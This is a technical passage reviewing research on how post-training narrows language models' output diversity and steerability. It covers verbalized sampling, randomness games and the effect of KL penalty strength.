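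Comparing ranks also misses some losses. A token counts as unshifted if it ranks first in both models, even if its probability rose from 40% to 99%. A model could therefore become overconfident or repetitive without any shifted tokens. One token can also determine the content of a whole answer. If "cannot" near the start turns a 500-token answer into a refusal, the other 499 tokens may all be unshifted.

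The post-trained model wrote the text used in this test, and the reverse KL is likewise an average over text the policy writes. The test therefore shows that the pretrained model could have written most of the post-trained model's answers. To find out what the post-trained model has stopped writing, one would sample varied answers from the pretrained model and check how highly the post-trained model ranks their tokens.

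Lin and colleagues also tried to get assistant-like behaviour from pretrained models without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, starts the prompt with general instructions and as few as three example answers written in an assistant's style. In their evaluation, pretrained models prompted this way could match or surpass Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. Much of what fine-tuning appears to add was therefore already available in the pretrained models, but this doesn't show that a prompt can restore what fine-tuning removes. The models date from 2023, and later reasoning models such as Olmo 3 Think may have changed in much more than style.

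### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the request to test whether variety remains in the model. They compared asking for one joke, asking for five jokes, and asking for five jokes with a probability for each, which they call verbalized sampling. Even a model that always gives its most likely response can produce variety when asked for five jokes, because its most likely response is then a list of different jokes.

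They also offer an explanation of why single answers become so similar. They argue that people who rate responses prefer familiar text, so the reward for a response y includes a bonus of α · log ρ(y), where ρ is the reference model and α is the strength of the preference. With this bonus, the ideal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to

ρ(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( q(y)/β )

where q is the true quality of the response. Among equally good responses, the ideal policy no longer keeps the reference's odds but raises them to a power above 1. If the reference gives one plot 40% and another 20%, a power of 3 changes the odds from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1.

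To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a preference dataset. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response that was more likely under a pretrained model, and the fitted α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power would be 6.7. However, they fitted α to log-likelihoods per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. Correcting for this would reduce the power to about 1.06 for a 100-token response. The preference for familiar text is well supported, but it may explain less of the lost variety than a power of 6.7 would imply.

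The main test of recovery used versions of Tulu-3 70B from successive stages of training. The researchers asked each version to continue poems and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. The pretrained model scored 45.4%.

| Stage | One poem per request | Several poems with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | about 30% |
| After DPO | 10.8% | about 30% |

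After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the pretrained model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary request, so it recovered a little over half of what the ordinary request had lost. DPO halved the diversity of poems from the ordinary request but hardly affected diversity under verbalized sampling, which means most of the loss at that stage was in the model's default answers. Zhang and colleagues give no β for this stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different KL penalty would have changed how much diversity post-training removed or how much a prompt could recover.

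The difference is clear in the stories that Zhang and colleagues reprint. A model asked to continue from the words "Without a goodbye" wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing during a dance.

Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. People rated the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4:

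| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the improvement, while asking for probabilities as well helped more with poems and stories than with jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports little advantage from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers if asked only to list them all, and 87.2% if also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

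Some of the recovered variety seems to reflect what models learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues used verbalized sampling to ask Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with a probability for each. Its average stated probabilities were within 0.12 nats of the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus. Asking for one state at a time kept producing the same few names, such as California and Texas. Across 40 such questions, verbalized sampling covered more of the correct answers, and nearly all the answers remained correct.

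*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists nine ways to increase diversity without training, five that change the prompt and four that change how tokens are sampled. Token-sampling methods are more limited because they can use only the probabilities the model gives for the current prompt, while a new prompt can change those probabilities. A higher temperature, for example, brings the probabilities of two story openings closer together but can't make them equal. Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches, using verbalized sampling with higher temperatures or min-p sampling, and got a better balance of quality and diversity.

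Variety that appears only on request is less useful during further training. *PRISM* (2026) notes that once a policy's samples become alike, reinforcement learning gets its feedback from variants of the same solution. A method the model could list if asked, but never uses to solve a problem, receives no reward.

### When the model can't be random on request

Items in a list are not independent samples, because a model writing its fifth joke can see the first four. West and Potts (2025) show why this matters in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared the base Llama-3.1 with four post-trained versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters: Meta's Instruct model, and Tulu-3 after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the full procedure.

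The simplest task was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10, and each model gave 1,500 valid answers. The pretrained models gave 7 slightly too often. The post-trained models gave it much more often, and Meta's Instruct models gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were at least about ten times as far from equal frequencies as the pretrained models' answers, and adjusting the temperature did not remove the bias. The prompt specified equal probabilities, so the bias was a failure to follow an instruction and not just a narrow default.

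Asking for ten numbers at once made the frequencies much more even. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu models came closer to equal frequencies than the pretrained model did. But the post-trained models did this partly by avoiding numbers they had already used. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The pretrained models most often produced three repeats, while every post-trained model most often produced none. When a model lists varied jokes, the variety may also come partly from avoiding jokes already on the list.

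West and Potts then had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. In rock paper scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities for its next move and always played against the likeliest one. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the likeliest hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost:

| Player | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
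|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Pretrained Llama-3.1 | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-3 after supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-3, full procedure | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The pretrained models did best in every column but were far from perfectly random. Post-trained models were more predictable after winning or tying a round than after losing one.

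These results measure what post-training loses in practice. West and Potts used the models as released and don't give β for DPO or for Tulu-3's final reinforcement-learning stage. Before either stage, supervised fine-tuning, which has no KL penalty, had already lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's hide-and-seek score from 51.0 to 6.2.

The last task was to write four-line poems. For each of four topics, people compared five poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models: the pretrained one, Llama-3.1 Instruct and the full Tulu-3. The pretrained model wrote the most original poem on every topic, but the best-liked poem on only one and the most pleasant on none. Preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34). Four topics are too few to say much about poetry, but if preferences elsewhere are similar, a reward model fitted to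 them gives a policy little reward for staying original.

The pretrained model's advantage can also disappear if only usable outputs count. Shypula and colleagues asked models to write any program that accepts a given kind of input. They counted a program only if it worked on every test input, and treated two programs as the same if they returned the same outputs on all of them. The preference-tuned models' working programs were less diverse than those of pretrained or SFT models, but the preference-tuned models wrote so many more of them that their overall diversity was higher. The comparison used released models trained with DPO, PPO or GRPO, so it does not isolate the effect of β either.

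A user can work around a model's failure to pick numbers randomly by supplying the randomness. If the model can state that each number has a one in eleven chance, it has the relevant knowledge, and an ordinary program can make the draw. *Forty Shades of Blue* also lists String Seed of Thought, a method that uses random strings as a source of variety.

### Steering a model towards another view

None of these recovery tests varied the KL penalty. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) varied it while studying how well a model can adopt a view that its training discouraged. The paper distinguishes a model's default from its steerability, its ability to take another perspective when told to. For example, an assistant that suggests meat recipes by default is still steerable if it switches to vegan recipes for a vegan user.

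Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The two answers represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end, then told each copy to answer according to one end or the other. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

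Supervised fine-tuning without a KL penalty reduced Llama-3.1's steerability on new questions from 88% to 0.9%. The loss was about the same on questions about work and family, two topics left out of training. The model's score for recognising which answer matched a described perspective also fell, from 76% to 11%. When steering failed, the model usually failed this recognition test too, so refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small part of the loss.

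The models had not completely lost the ability to argue for the discouraged side, and often still could when Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options and let them write freely. Their score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. In the multiple-choice test, many of the same models chose the trained answer whatever the instruction.

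A short round of further training restored much more. The researchers trained the models only to recognise which answer matched each perspective, and steerability on the multiple-choice questions rose to 95%. The models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. This suggests that the ability was easy to recover, though some of it may have been new, because recognition rose to 94%, well above its original 76%. The recognition questions were also worded similarly to the steering instructions, which could have made the transfer easier.

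### What a stronger penalty protects

Dierking and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in their DPO and RLHF runs. Their β is the inverse of the usual KL coefficient, so the values below are converted to the usual form, where a larger number means a stronger penalty.

With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini favoured the trained side almost completely by default at every KL coefficient from 0.05 to 2. Its steerability, meaning its ability to give the other answer when told to, stayed above 80% at a coefficient of 2 but fell below 25% at 0.05. The stronger penalty preserved this ability but not a balanced default, so a test of default answers alone would have missed its benefit.

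RLHF on Llama-3.1 gave less consistent results. At KL coefficients of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the final models chose the trained side by default on 52%, 57% and 69% of questions. At 0.02 and below, they chose it on 86% to 96%. Multiple-choice steerability declined during training at every coefficient, and faster under weaker penalties. But when the models wrote freely, the loss of steerability depended on how long training had lasted, and it was no smaller under the strongest penalties. The final free-writing score was 4.31 at a coefficient of 0.1 and 5.38 at 0.001, down from 6.28 before training.

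The way the researchers computed the penalty may explain the difference. They compared only the relative probabilities of the two supplied answers. If a model gave these answers 95% of its probability before training and 13% afterwards, with the odds between them unchanged, the penalty would be zero, although the KL over all possible outputs would be at least 2.2 nats. In the experiment, the final models trained with a coefficient of 0.1 gave the two answer letters an average of 13% of the probability, compared with 91% to 95% before training. The multiple-choice scores for these models therefore compare two small probabilities, and the penalty didn't limit how the models wrote without answer options. A penalty on whole free-text responses might protect steerability better, but these runs didn't test one. Each setting also had only one run per dimension and side, so the variation between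 random seeds is unknown.

Dierking and colleagues propose a second penalty for prompts on which several views should appear. It measures the KL divergence between the mix of views in the model's responses and a mix that the developer chooses. In theory, the best policy under this penalty changes how often each view appears but keeps the RLHF policy's distribution of responses within each view. In two preliminary tests, the method raised the reward on one cultural dimension while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target.
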